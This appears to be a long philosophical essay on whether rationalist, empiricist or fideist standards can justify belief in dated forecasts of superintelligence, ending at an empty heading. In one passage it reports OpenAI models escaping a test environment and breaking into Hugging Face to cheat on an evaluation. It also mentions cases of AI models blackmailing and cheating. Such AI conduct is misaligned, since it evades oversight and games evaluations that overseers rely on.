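# Empiricism, Rationalism and Fideism as Standards for Believing in Unseen Future Events

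## What the three positions require of a belief about the future

Some claims about the future would change how nearly everyone ought to live if they were true, but nobody can check them today. A preacher may announce the Second Coming, for example, or an engineer may predict machines far more intelligent than any human being. People who hear such claims have to decide how much to believe them before the event, while the decision can still make a difference. Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, offers several rules for deciding. Roughly, rationalists require a belief to be supported by argument, empiricists require support from experience, and fideists accept some beliefs without enough of either. Philosophers have used all three terms in more than one sense, so a belief that is acceptable under one definition of empiricism can fail under another.

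Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello proposed definitions specifically for claims about unseen future events in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012). They asked what basis people have for believing in the Singularity, meaning the arrival on Earth of computing machines vastly more intelligent than humans, and concluded that the basis is fideistic.

### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

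Bringsjord and colleagues put the Singularity in a class of events that are "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed". Temporally removed events lie outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their examples of this property alone include the Resurrection, the First World War, the death of Hitler, the Second Coming, the collapse of a vast part of California into the Pacific after an earthquake, and the arrival of highly intelligent aliens in 2020. They illustrated the other two properties with Christian doctrine, chiefly the Resurrection and the virgin birth, and then gave a general test. A proposition is weighty and unseen when it directly entails a being or event that (1) would lead rational agents to change their beliefs and behaviour significantly if it occurred or if they knew it was coming, and (2) involves beings that are so far invisible. Although they did not call the Singularity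 supernatural, they thought it has the structure of a miracle claim, because people who expect it already rearrange their plans around it and no one has yet encountered the machines.

Condition (2) is narrower than it needs to be. If most of California were about to fall into the sea, millions of people would have reason to move, and nobody has seen it happen. Yet condition (2) excludes this event because it involves only rock and water, not beings. The authors' reasoning does not seem to depend on that restriction, so the condition should require only that nobody has observed the event. If we also leave out the past, unseen future events are those that would change what rational people believe and do, that nobody has observed, and that lie beyond the immediate future.

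Leaving out the past matters because one of the three standards depends heavily on witnesses. Someone may have witnessed an alleged miracle and left a report of it, but a future event has no witnesses.

### The 2012 definitions

Write P for the proposition that some event of this class occurs. The three views are then:

- Rationalism: whoever believes P must have a deductive proof or argument for it, in which every inference is formally valid and every premise is at least probable.
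- Empiricism: whoever believes P must have "direct, neurobiologically normal sense perception" of the being or event that P is about, which makes P evident. A formally valid deduction may then extend what perception has supplied.
- Fideism: one ought to believe P "despite having little or no evidence" for it. In terms of arguments, every argument for P contains at least one proposition that is counterbalanced (supported no better than its denial) or worse.

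An argument is formally valid if its form guarantees a true conclusion whenever the premises are true. "Probable" and "evident" are grades on a scale of evidence taken from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. What a healthy person sees on the desk in front of them is evident. The top grade is "certain", and only truths such as 1 = 1 reach it.

Rationalism comes in three strengths. The weak form requires only probable premises, the moderate form requires each premise to be at least evident, and the strong form requires a proof from certain premises. Bringsjord and colleagues hold the strong form, which is severe. Their example of something a strong rationalist may safely believe is "1 = 1 or Q", where Q can be any proposition. That statement is true because 1 = 1, and it gives no information about Q.

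All three positions are rules about what a believer ought to have on hand, not descriptions of how people form beliefs. Suppose a woman first expected thinking machines because of a novel she read at twelve, and later worked out a valid argument for them from premises she can defend. The weak rationalist has no objection to her belief, since the novel only explains how she first came to it. Her brother heard the same argument in a lecture and found it convincing, but has forgotten all of it except the last line. His belief fails the weak rationalist's test because he no longer has the argument, even though it is what convinced him. Locke's standard in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* is more lenient. He thought most people cannot keep the proofs of their opinions in view, and that it is enough to have examined the matter carefully once and to remember having done so. The brother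 would meet this standard if he remembers examining the argument carefully at the time.

Rationalism and empiricism each set a condition on belief, whereas fideism, as the authors word it, is an instruction to believe. That instruction cannot sensibly cover every P. If one prophet predicts a day of judgement in 2040 and another predicts it in 2050, neither with any evidence, nobody can believe both. The workable reading is that one may, or should, believe *some* claims without adequate evidence. Bringsjord and Bringsjord had put the view more strongly in an earlier abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, which has the same title as the later chapter. It described fideists as believing with no evidence, "or even because one has hard evidence to the contrary". The chapter keeps that extreme as the "bravest" kind of fideism, with Kierkegaard as its example, but also includes a timid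 kind, in which a premise is merely counterbalanced.

### What the words usually mean

In the history of philosophy, "empiricism" and "rationalism" usually have a different meaning from the one used here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) describes a dispute over where our concepts and knowledge come from. Rationalists think that reason yields some substantive knowledge of the world that the senses could not supply. Descartes claimed to know by intuition, meaning direct intellectual insight, and by deduction that God exists and that mind and body are distinct substances. Leibniz argued from mathematics. He held that the senses show us only particular instances, and that no number of agreeing instances establishes that something must be so, or that it will happen the same way next time. Since we do know necessary truths in arithmetic and geometry,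 he concluded that they must come from another source. Empiricists reply that experience, including experience of one's own mental operations, is the only source of knowledge about the external world, and that reason by itself traces relations among ideas we already have.

The same entry warns that the labels fit real philosophers loosely. Descartes relied on observation in his natural philosophy, and Locke, the model empiricist, thought reason could discover moral truths.

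The 2012 version of rationalism sets standards for the form of an argument and the quality of its premises but doesn't restrict where the premises come from, so it allows more sources than the old definition did. Its main examples of evident propositions are things people see. An argument based entirely on premises learned by sight could therefore satisfy a moderate rationalist of the 2012 kind, and Descartes's intellectual insight would be needed for little except checking the steps.

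The change in empiricism is in the opposite direction and much larger. Locke held that our sensory *knowledge* of outside things extends only to what is acting on our senses at the time. That view alone would put him close to the 2012 definition. But he thought that we conduct most of life by assent, which falls short of knowledge and should follow probability. When our own constant observation agrees with everyone else's, Locke wrote, we do not doubt a prediction that the same thing will happen again, such as that fire will warm a man or that iron will sink in water. Where the senses cannot reach at all, he allowed analogy. Because creatures below us differ from one another by small steps, he thought it may be probable that ranks of intelligent beings rise above us in the same gradual way. He was thinking of spirits, and the argument is not strong, because a series can stop. Still, it shows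 a leading empiricist using observed creatures to give some probability to superior intelligences that nobody has seen.

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), was more explicit about the future. A man who believes that an absent friend is in France will give another fact as his reason, perhaps a letter, and he connects the two by cause and effect. Experience alone teaches which causes go with which effects. Someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons justly, even if the June week turns out wet. Where experience has been uniform, a wise person treats it as "full proof" that the event will come. Where it has been mixed, he weighs the cases, and a hundred on one side against fifty on the other leave him with a doubtful expectation. Hume also held that custom, not argument, carries the mind from past to future. This is a serious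 worry about the procedure, but he did not conclude that wise people should give it up.

*Inductive empiricism*, the standard of Locke and Hume, lets observed cases support claims about unobserved ones. *Strict empiricism*, the standard of 2012, requires perception of the thing itself. No belief in an unseen future event can meet the strict standard, because an event is no longer unseen or in the future once somebody observes it. This follows from the definitions alone, without any facts about machines, so failing the strict standard does not count against one forecast more than another.

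The paper does not seem to keep to the strict standard throughout. As examples of empiricist argument, it cites scholar Gary Habermas's case for the Resurrection and philosopher Richard Swinburne's case for the Incarnation. Both men wrote in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and witnessed neither event, so they could rely only on other people's reports and what else they knew. If an empiricist can accept such indirect evidence about the past, it is hard to see why indirect evidence about the future should count for nothing.

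### An eclipse next year

An everyday prediction helps show what each standard does. NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* lists a total solar eclipse on 2 August 2027, greatest at 10:07 Universal Time in Egypt, with 6 minutes and 23 seconds of totality. The path crosses parts of southern Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, according to National Geographic. The 2012 definitions officially cover only weighty claims, and this one is not weighty, since few people will change their lives over it. It is still a fair test of the standards because the eclipse is months away, nobody has seen it, and almost everyone would call belief in it reasonable.

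The prediction can take the form of a deductive argument:

1. On a given date the Sun, Earth and Moon have certain positions and velocities.
2. Until August 2027 they will move as the equations of celestial mechanics describe.
3. Bodies with those positions and velocities, moving in that way, will bring the Moon's shadow onto the Earth on 2 August 2027.
4. Therefore there will be a solar eclipse on that day.

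The argument is valid. Astronomers have measured what (1) states, and they do calculations like (3) in bulk. The site that carries EclipseWise's *Eclipses During 2027* covers 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and 3000 CE, and much of it rests on an ephemeris, a computed table of positions, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Premise (2) is harder to support. Hume remarked that "the sun will not rise tomorrow" implies no contradiction, and neither does the claim that the Moon will stray from its path next spring. Premise (2) is therefore not certain, so strong rationalism does not permit belief in the eclipse. Moderate rationalism permits it only if (2) is evident, and a regularity that extends into next August is unlikely to count as evident if the evident consists mostly of what people perceive. Weak rationalism easily permits the belief.

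Even the eclipse's predicted clock time includes an estimate, because nobody can measure next year's rotation of the Earth in advance. NASA's figures include a correction of 76.0 seconds for irregularities in that rotation. In a comment published with the chapter by Bringsjord and colleagues, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge remarked that pure rationalism "is not much use outside of mathematics". The eclipse example supports his remark when it is applied to the strong form of rationalism.

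Strict empiricism also cannot justify the belief in advance. Although the claim is about the Sun and Moon, which are already in plain view, seeing them does not make it evident that they will line up in August, and any deduction from the sighting needs premise (2), which nobody sees. A strict empiricist therefore has to wait until the day to believe the claim, and one in New Zealand can never believe it, because New Zealand will be on the night side of the Earth at the time. An inductive empiricist can believe it now, because predictions made by the same methods have repeatedly come true.

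A man who knows nothing of the calculation or the track record might simply feel that an eclipse is due on 2 August. A fideist could approve of his belief, which is almost certainly true, but his feeling gives him no better grounds for it than picking the date at random would.

Unlike him and the astronomers, most people who believe in the eclipse reason that eclipse predictions have come true in the past, so this one will too. That argument is not formally valid, so it fails the rationalist definition, and it involves no perception of the event. It does not fit the definition of fideism either, because nothing in it is as weak as counterbalanced. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that the basis for a belief of this sort conforms to only one of their three views, but this basis conforms to none. The argument becomes valid, and acceptable to a weak rationalist, if we add the premise that the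 next prediction will turn out like the earlier ones. The past successes then serve only as inductive support for that premise, so any real disagreement will be about how probable it is.

### The forecast

The definitions were built for the case of superintelligence, machine intelligence far above that of any human, which is a much harder case than the eclipse. The forecast is that such machines will arrive by a stated date. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, with AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop.

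On that timetable the eclipse and the machines could arrive in the same year, but the grounds for expecting them are very different. Astronomers have a long record of earlier eclipses. Superintelligence has never arrived before, and nobody has equations that predict its date from today's research as celestial mechanics predicts the Moon's position. An inductive empiricist has to argue from similar cases, such as the growth of machine abilities so far, and Hume thought such arguments were stronger the more closely the cases resembled each other. A rationalist needs premises about what researchers and their machines will do. Both also need to know which claim they are defending, because "may arrive as soon as next year" is much weaker than "will arrive next year", and a person can accept the first while giving the second very little credence.

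## Stating the forecast so that it can be judged

"Superintelligence is coming" is too vague to judge by any of the three standards. It could mean several different things, and evidence for one may not support another. Turning it into a claim that can be judged takes five steps: state the event as a proposition, date it, define its key term, list the conditions it assumes, and say what observation would count for or against it.

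### From an event to a dated proposition

People speak of believing in the Singularity as they might speak of believing in a general. Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that belief in an event is an odd notion, and they read the phrase as belief that the event will occur. This change is necessary because the conclusion of an argument has to be true or false, and an event is neither. It also removes other things "believing in" can imply, such as hope or loyalty. An investor can hope for thinking machines and still judge that they probably won't arrive.

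The proposition then needs a date. Bringsjord and colleagues took "near future" to mean less than a century, and thought this charitable because the best-known forecasters had named much earlier dates. The argument they were attacking, from the philosopher Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), had allowed "within centuries", which they rejected as too wide a range for a foreseeable future.

A forecast with a longer deadline is a weaker claim, because any machine that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2100. Nobody can consistently think the 2030 claim more probable. To expect superintelligence next year, a person has to know a good deal about present systems, how fast they are improving and what might hold them up. Someone who expects it within several centuries may need only to think that such machines are possible and that people will keep trying to build them. Chalmers relied on this difference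 in a later reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had objected that existing AI was far from human level. Chalmers answered that this distance might count against human-level machines within years, and perhaps within decades, but was little evidence against a claim about centuries.

Another of his answers shows how much work the date can do. Some critics thought the brain too complex for anyone to copy in software before long. Chalmers guessed that by the end of this century people will simulate single cells and their connections very well. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Suppose they are exactly right. They then support belief in human-level machines within three centuries, but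 give no support to belief in superintelligence within one, which is what Bringsjord and colleagues asked about. (Chalmers had other routes in mind as well, and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.)

### Three definitions of the machine

Most later authors start from the definition that the statistician Good (1965) gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chalmers). To apply the definition, one checks whether the machine far surpasses every person at each intellectual activity.

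Chalmers used three grades of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also called superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define any of the three. The published paper does define them, though the comparison with a mouse is helpful only if intelligence can be measured on some scale. Chalmers assumed such a scale at first, for simplicity. He also assumed that speed is separate from intelligence, so a machine is not more intelligent just because it is faster.

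Vinge's definition depends on speed. In the comment that appeared with the 2012 chapter, he wrote that the hard thing to accept is that a mind equivalent to a human one could run on a computer at all. A fairly good criterion for this is Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Vinge then imagined taking a machine that passes the test and running it much faster, and called the result "weak superhumanity". He called it "weak" because he thought there was a lot more to superhuman intelligence than speed.

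If a mind of average ability ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would get through a year of continuous thought in under nine hours. It would be superhuman by Vinge's definition but only AI, not AI+, by Chalmers's. Under Good's wording, it is unclear whether a mathematician who does a colleague's year of work in one day has "far surpassed" her or only finished sooner. Two people could therefore agree about everything such a machine did and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

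The verb in a forecast needs as much care as the noun. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, began by predicting that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". This is a weaker claim than that superhuman intelligence will exist, because people can have the means to build something and not build it.

### Whether a believer must know what the difference consists in

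Bringsjord and colleagues had a deeper objection to all such definitions. They reasoned that anyone who accepts the argument for superintelligence claims to know that machines more intelligent than humans will probably arrive, and that a person who knows this must surely know what the difference in intelligence consists of. They searched believers' writings for an account of that difference and report that they "come up utterly empty". They thought that believing without such an account looks and feels like fideism.

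They also specified that an acceptable account would name mathematical functions (rules that assign an output to each input) that the machines can compute and humans cannot. Better chess would not qualify, because a perfect chess algorithm has long been known and only the speed to run it is missing. Aliens who played invincible chess on fast hardware would not impress them, and neither would a machine that drove every vehicle on the planet at once, which they expected fairly soon. They regarded such machines as "just fast processors" with a rather trivial core.

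The demand for a theory of superintelligence is too strong. Cooks could tell that one pan was hotter than another long before physicists knew what heat was, and a farmer can know that a collie is cleverer than a sheep without a theory of either animal's mind. Similarly, a believer in superintelligence needs a test that would distinguish a superintelligent machine from a human-level one, but doesn't need a theory of what makes them different.

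Requiring greater intelligence to compute new functions also gives odd results for creatures we already know. Chalmers made this point in reply to a journal article in which Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could never create machines of a higher computational class. Chalmers observed that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the class of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, yet they differ enormously in intelligence in the ordinary sense. If differences in intelligence had to be differences of class, Einstein would be no more intelligent than a mouse. Einstein's brain does compute things in practice that a mouse's cannot, as Bringsjord could reply, but that is a difference in what each brain achieves with its actual memory, time and organisation. If such differences count for Einstein, they must also count for machines.

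The event counts as weighty because of what the machines would do, so it hardly matters for this forecast that Bringsjord and colleagues could still say a fast, trivial machine isn't *really* intelligent. Chalmers proposed measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they weren't truly intelligent.

### Whether there is a scale at all

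Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, saw no non-arbitrary way to reduce intelligence to one number. They defined intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are very many possible goals and environments to sort and weight. A system might score 3.56 on one model of intelligence and very differently on another that is about equally plausible. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and they proposed dropping the sequence from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.

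Their argument weakens the mouse comparison. "As far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" requires a scale on which distances can be compared, and Chalmers himself noted that his reasoning could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one.

It does much less harm to Good's definition. Suppose a machine's score *mᵢ* is higher than the best human score *hᵢ* on every task *i* in a list. Then Σ*wᵢmᵢ* is greater than Σ*wᵢhᵢ* for any positive weights *wᵢ*, so nobody has to find the correct weights to rank the machine first. If the machine loses on even one task, the weights matter again, because a person who cares enough about that task can rank the human first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. They may be right, which is a reason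 to doubt that Good's machine will arrive, but his definition would still be intelligible.

Somebody still has to choose the list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defines superintelligence in terms of "virtually all domains of interest", and those will be the domains that interest humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that human interests will distort any measure people devise. Chalmers answered that such a measure will at least capture something people care about, and that answer seems sufficient.

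Chalmers also showed how to restate the forecast without the word "intelligence". His version starts with a capacity G, such as programming ability, where more of G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems with G. It adds a capacity H that people care about, perhaps a particular kind of reasoning, which rises once G has risen enough. The forecast is then that both G and H will far exceed human levels. He admitted that it is an open question how closely such capacities go together, and anyone who adopts this version has to answer it for their chosen H.

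### What the forecast assumes

Most forecasts rest on the unstated assumption that things will go on as they are. Chalmers stated his assumption by adding "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples would be a nuclear war, a ban on research, or a general loss of interest in building the machines.

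If every obstacle counted as a defeater, the forecast could never be wrong. Chalmers therefore excluded obstacles that lie in the capacities themselves. If well-funded laboratories worked undisturbed for centuries and each generation of machines improved less than the one before, his forecast would have failed. He conceded that shortages of resources could be classed either way, so forecasters who expect trouble over chips or electricity should say in advance whether they would count it as a defeater.

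A conditional forecast is also weaker than it may sound. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that superintelligence will arrive by her date if no defeater intervenes, and 70 per cent confident that none will. Her confidence that it will arrive by then is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. Bringsjord and colleagues left out both the defeaters and the time limits when they set out Chalmers's argument, so they tested a bolder claim than he had made.

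### What would count against it

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some observation that people could in principle make. "All ravens are black" meets this standard because one white raven would refute it. "There are white ravens" does not, because finding one would prove it but no failed search could refute it, since a white raven may live somewhere else. An undated forecast that superintelligence will arrive cannot be refuted either, because superintelligence could always arrive later. Adding a deadline makes the forecast refutable. If the deadline is the end of 2030 and no machine meets the definition of superintelligence by then, the forecast is false.

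Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to judge. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but an event with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen four times in ten, so the miss counts against his forecast without strictly refuting it. Judging whether the odds were any good takes many forecasts from the same person. Popper's test also does not sort true claims from false ones, or reasonable beliefs from unreasonable ones. The claim that white ravens exist fails the test because no search could rule them out, but it may well be true.

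In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, argue that the forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cannot be tested. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AIs trained by anything like present methods will develop alien preferences and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence, but they ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems that people can examine now. Most chatbots behave well, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendliness shows little about a system trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that any behaviour would then fit a hidden plot, and they compare the reply to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office.

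In the comments under the essay, one reader argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so both sides should expect its absence today, and that a sound chain of reasoning is evidence even without an experiment. This is fair, since an observation that a theory and its rival both predict cannot decide between them. But the defenders then need to name another observation that could decide, and make it before the machines are too powerful to stop. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent could be just as dangerous. That weakens one of the essay's main rebuttals. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of blackmail, cheating and antisemitism by AI models, and Barnett and colleagues had dismissed them as human rather than alien failings.

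Barnett and colleagues also make two complaints that are hard to reconcile. They say that the theory yields no testable predictions about present systems, but also that it most naturally predicts AIs plotting against us, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If it does predict that, the theory is testable and is doing badly. The complaint about testability then applies only to the theory's defenders, who, according to the essay, have met each new piece of evidence by saying that their view always allowed for it. Writing predictions down beforehand would prevent this, and would be equally useful to Barnett and colleagues. They expect developers to make AI safe by finding and fixing faults, and could say how bad an incident would have to be for them to abandon that expectation.

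The book's central claim meets Popper's condition, since it would be false if people built superintelligence by present methods and were still alive long afterwards. This is a poor test to rely on, because if the claim is true, nobody will survive to record the result.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity was no longer a future event: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote much the same thing about the singularity.

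Journalists and critics interpreted the sentence differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez told *Fortune*'s readers that the singularity meant AI that surpasses humans. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) told ABC News's readers that it meant AI that can improve itself. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told *Fortune* that it would involve people losing control of an AI that set its own goals and sustained itself. He thought this had not happened, because OpenAI's models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

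Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, held that "singularity" has "a precise meaning", taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argued that Altman's systems do neither, partly because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs and people start every new round of training. But the meaning was not settled in 2010, when Chalmers distinguished a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and the one he preferred, an intelligence explosion. Riemer and Peter also denied that humans and machines are moving up a single scale of intelligence. If so, the claim that machines have surpassed us is undefined rather than false, and they cannot count it as a test that Altman's systems failed.

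Altman may have meant none of these things. In a 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he had described a gradual change in which new abilities soon become routine. As Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out, any new capability could then pass for another sign that the change has come. It is hard to think of a sign that it hasn't, so nobody can show Altman to be wrong. His critics are left refuting claims he may not have made, and a listener who wonders whether to change career or move her savings learns nothing she can use.

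The predictions in the 2025 post were easier to judge. According to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may see" robots able to do tasks in the real world. Both predictions include a year and a kind of machine. But because the second says only "may", it would not be proved wrong if no such robots appeared in 2027.

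### One forecast in three checkable versions

A month before the podcast, *Fortune* ran a headline that can serve as an exercise: Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Even the date is loose, since "by 2030" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. "Surpass" and "human intelligence" could mean anything in the definitions above. Here are three ways of tightening it, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

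1. By 31 December 2030, one AI system will beat the best available human specialist at every one of 100 intellectual tasks, with blind judging, on a list that an independent panel publishes before the end of 2026. A single task on which the human still wins at the deadline makes the forecast false.
2. By 31 December 2030, an AI system that passes a day-long Turing test will also complete 20 projects, each of which takes a skilled person a year, in under nine hours apiece. The organisers draw the projects by lot from different professions and use only work that a person can do entirely at a computer. Blind judges must rate every result at least as good as the human one.
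3. By 31 December 2030, an AI system will design and train a successor without human help, the successor will do the same, and each will beat its predecessor by an agreed margin on a programming test fixed in advance. If people supply any of the ideas or corrections, the attempt doesn't count.

All three need the same exception. If a war or a legal ban halts the training of large AI systems for more than a year before the deadline, the forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure.

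The list of 100 tasks follows Good, the year-long projects follow Vinge, and the chain of successors tests the self-amplifying capacity that Chalmers called G. A machine could pass one of these tests and fail another. A chain of machines might grow steadily better at programming and still lose to a human at one of the 100 tasks, perhaps judging a poem. A fast imitation of an average office worker might finish all 20 projects without being able to design a better version of itself. None of the three tests would establish AI++, which is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, so a believer in AI++ has to say what further test would show it. Someone who agreed with the general forecast might, after reading the specific versions, give one even odds and another one chance in twenty.

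## Grading the evidence for a premise and for a conclusion

Once a forecast is definite enough to be true or false, people can ask how well the evidence supports it. The 2012 standards require grades of support, because strong, moderate and weak rationalists disagree only about how well supported a premise has to be. Bringsjord and colleagues took their grading scale from the 1977 edition of Roderick Chisholm's textbook *Theory of Knowledge*. They also used a rule for passing a grade from premises to conclusion, but that rule is much less safe to rely on than the scale.

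### Nine grades

There are nine grades, and the middle one is "counterbalanced". Above it, in rising order, are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". Below it are four negative grades, the lowest of which is "certainly false".

Suppose a woman is sitting at her kitchen table on a Tuesday evening. It is certain for her that she seems to hear rain, because she can hardly be wrong about how things seem to her, even if there is no rain. It is evident that there is a cup of tea in front of her, because she can see it, but she could be hallucinating, so this belief falls below certain, the top grade. It is beyond reasonable doubt that her neighbour is at home, because his car is in the drive and she can hear him practising the piano, as he does every night. Bringsjord and colleagues compare this grade to the standard an American jury needs to convict someone of murder.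 It is only probable that her sister will phone tonight, because she phones most Tuesdays.

Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* has a good example of a counterbalanced proposition: that the number of people now living on Earth is odd. According to the 2012 chapter, a purely rational agent would not bet for or against such a proposition. This must mean a bet at even odds, because anyone sensible would stake one pound to win ten that the number is odd. A proposition can be counterbalanced for someone who has plenty of evidence or for someone who has none. For example, a defendant's guilt may be counterbalanced both for a juror who has heard two equally convincing witnesses contradict each other and for a juror who heard none of the testimony.

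A grade describes one person's evidence at one time, so a high grade does not guarantee truth. Chisholm accepted in 1977 that a proposition can be both evident and false. Dascal and Amir, in *Inadequacies of Chisholm's Definitions of the Evident*, give the example of the sun moving around us in the sky.

### One relation behind the grades

Chisholm did not define his grades by percentages. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* explains, he started from one undefined relation, "more reasonable than", and applied it to the attitudes a person can take to a proposition: believing it, disbelieving it or withholding judgement. In simplified wording, the positive grades are then:

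- Probable: believing the proposition is more reasonable than disbelieving it.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- Evident: it is beyond reasonable doubt, and anything more reasonable to believe is certain.
- Certain: it is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe.

Chisholm called the lowest of these "some presumption in its favour", which "probable" seems to replace in the 2012 list. A proposition is counterbalanced when neither believing nor disbelieving it is more reasonable than the other.

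The woman at the table has better reason to believe that her sister will phone than that she won't, but it is most reasonable to wait and see. Waiting to see whether the pianist next door is at home would be silly. This difference is awkward for weak rationalism, which accepts merely probable premises, because by Chisholm's definitions withholding judgement on such a premise may be more reasonable than believing it. Weak rationalists can reply that they hold such premises tentatively, but then they should hold the conclusion tentatively too, and the 2012 definition does not account for how firmly a belief is held.

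Moderate rationalism depends on the word "evident", which Chisholm defined in three ways. In 1966 he made it the highest grade, so nothing could be more reasonable to believe than an evident proposition. Dascal and Amir thought this too restrictive, because Chisholm also held that people can know only what is evident to them. In 1977 Chisholm ranked "certain" above "evident". In 1979 he tried a third definition, which Dascal and Amir proved makes everything beyond reasonable doubt evident. A moderate rationalist who adopted the 1979 definition would therefore have to accept any premise that met the standard of proof for a murder conviction, but could accept very few premises under the 1966 definition.

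### A formal version

*Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) defines "more reasonable" in three clauses so that software can reason with Chisholm's grades. If both propositions have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable. If either one lacks a probability but both follow from what the reasoner already accepts, the one with the easier proof, which might mean the shorter proof, is more reasonable. Otherwise, the more reasonable proposition is the one the reasoner could derive with the smaller change to their existing beliefs.

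They illustrated the last clause with a murder case. A detective knows that either Alice or Bob is guilty, that the murderer owned the gun at the time, and that Alice had owned it earlier. The detective can derive Alice's guilt by assuming only that she kept the gun, but to derive Bob's must assume that it changed hands, perhaps in a sale. The second assumption is bigger, so there is some presumption in favour of Alice's guilt. If the detective becomes certain that she kept the gun, her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

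Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's list has five positive grades where the 2012 list has four: acceptable, some presumption in favour, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. A proposition is acceptable if withholding judgement is not more reasonable than believing it. In Chisholm's 1977 edition, according to Dascal and Amir, whatever is acceptable also has some presumption in its favour, which makes "acceptable" the higher grade. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proved the opposite, but they assumed that whenever believing something is more reasonable than disbelieving it, believing it is also more reasonable than not believing it. If a bent coin lands heads 51 times in 100, believing that the next toss will be heads is slightly more reasonable than believing that it won't. That doesn't mean one should believe in heads rather than have no belief about the toss, so Chisholm's order looks right.

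The lists also differ in how they grade what a person sees, which is evident in the 2012 chapter but certain in the 2017 system. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, a later paper from Bringsjord's group, grades it as evident again. Its scale has eleven grades, with both "likely" and "more likely than not" between counterbalanced and beyond reasonable doubt.

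### The weakest-link rule

A rationalist who has graded every premise still needs a grade for the conclusion. The weakest-link rule gives the conclusion the grade of the lowest-graded premise or step in the argument for it. Bringsjord and colleagues stated the rule for the steps of an argument in a footnote and also applied it to premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord made it a formal rule of inference and barred combining beliefs more than two grades apart.

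A conclusion can be less certain than its weakest premise, because premises can fail separately. A traveller who has to catch three trains, each with a 70 per cent chance of running, has less than a 70 per cent chance of getting home. The rule that a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise sounds obvious when an argument is compared to a chain, but every link of a chain bears the same load, so if the weakest link holds, the others will too.

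*Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes the principle that an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest part from the looser principle that it is at most that strong. Multiplying probabilities satisfies the looser principle, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smallest of them. A critic needs only this principle, since if one indispensable premise is counterbalanced, the argument cannot make its conclusion probable, however good the other premises are. Someone who defends a forecast by pointing out that every premise is probable needs the stricter principle, which does not hold for probabilities.

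### The arithmetic of uncertain premises

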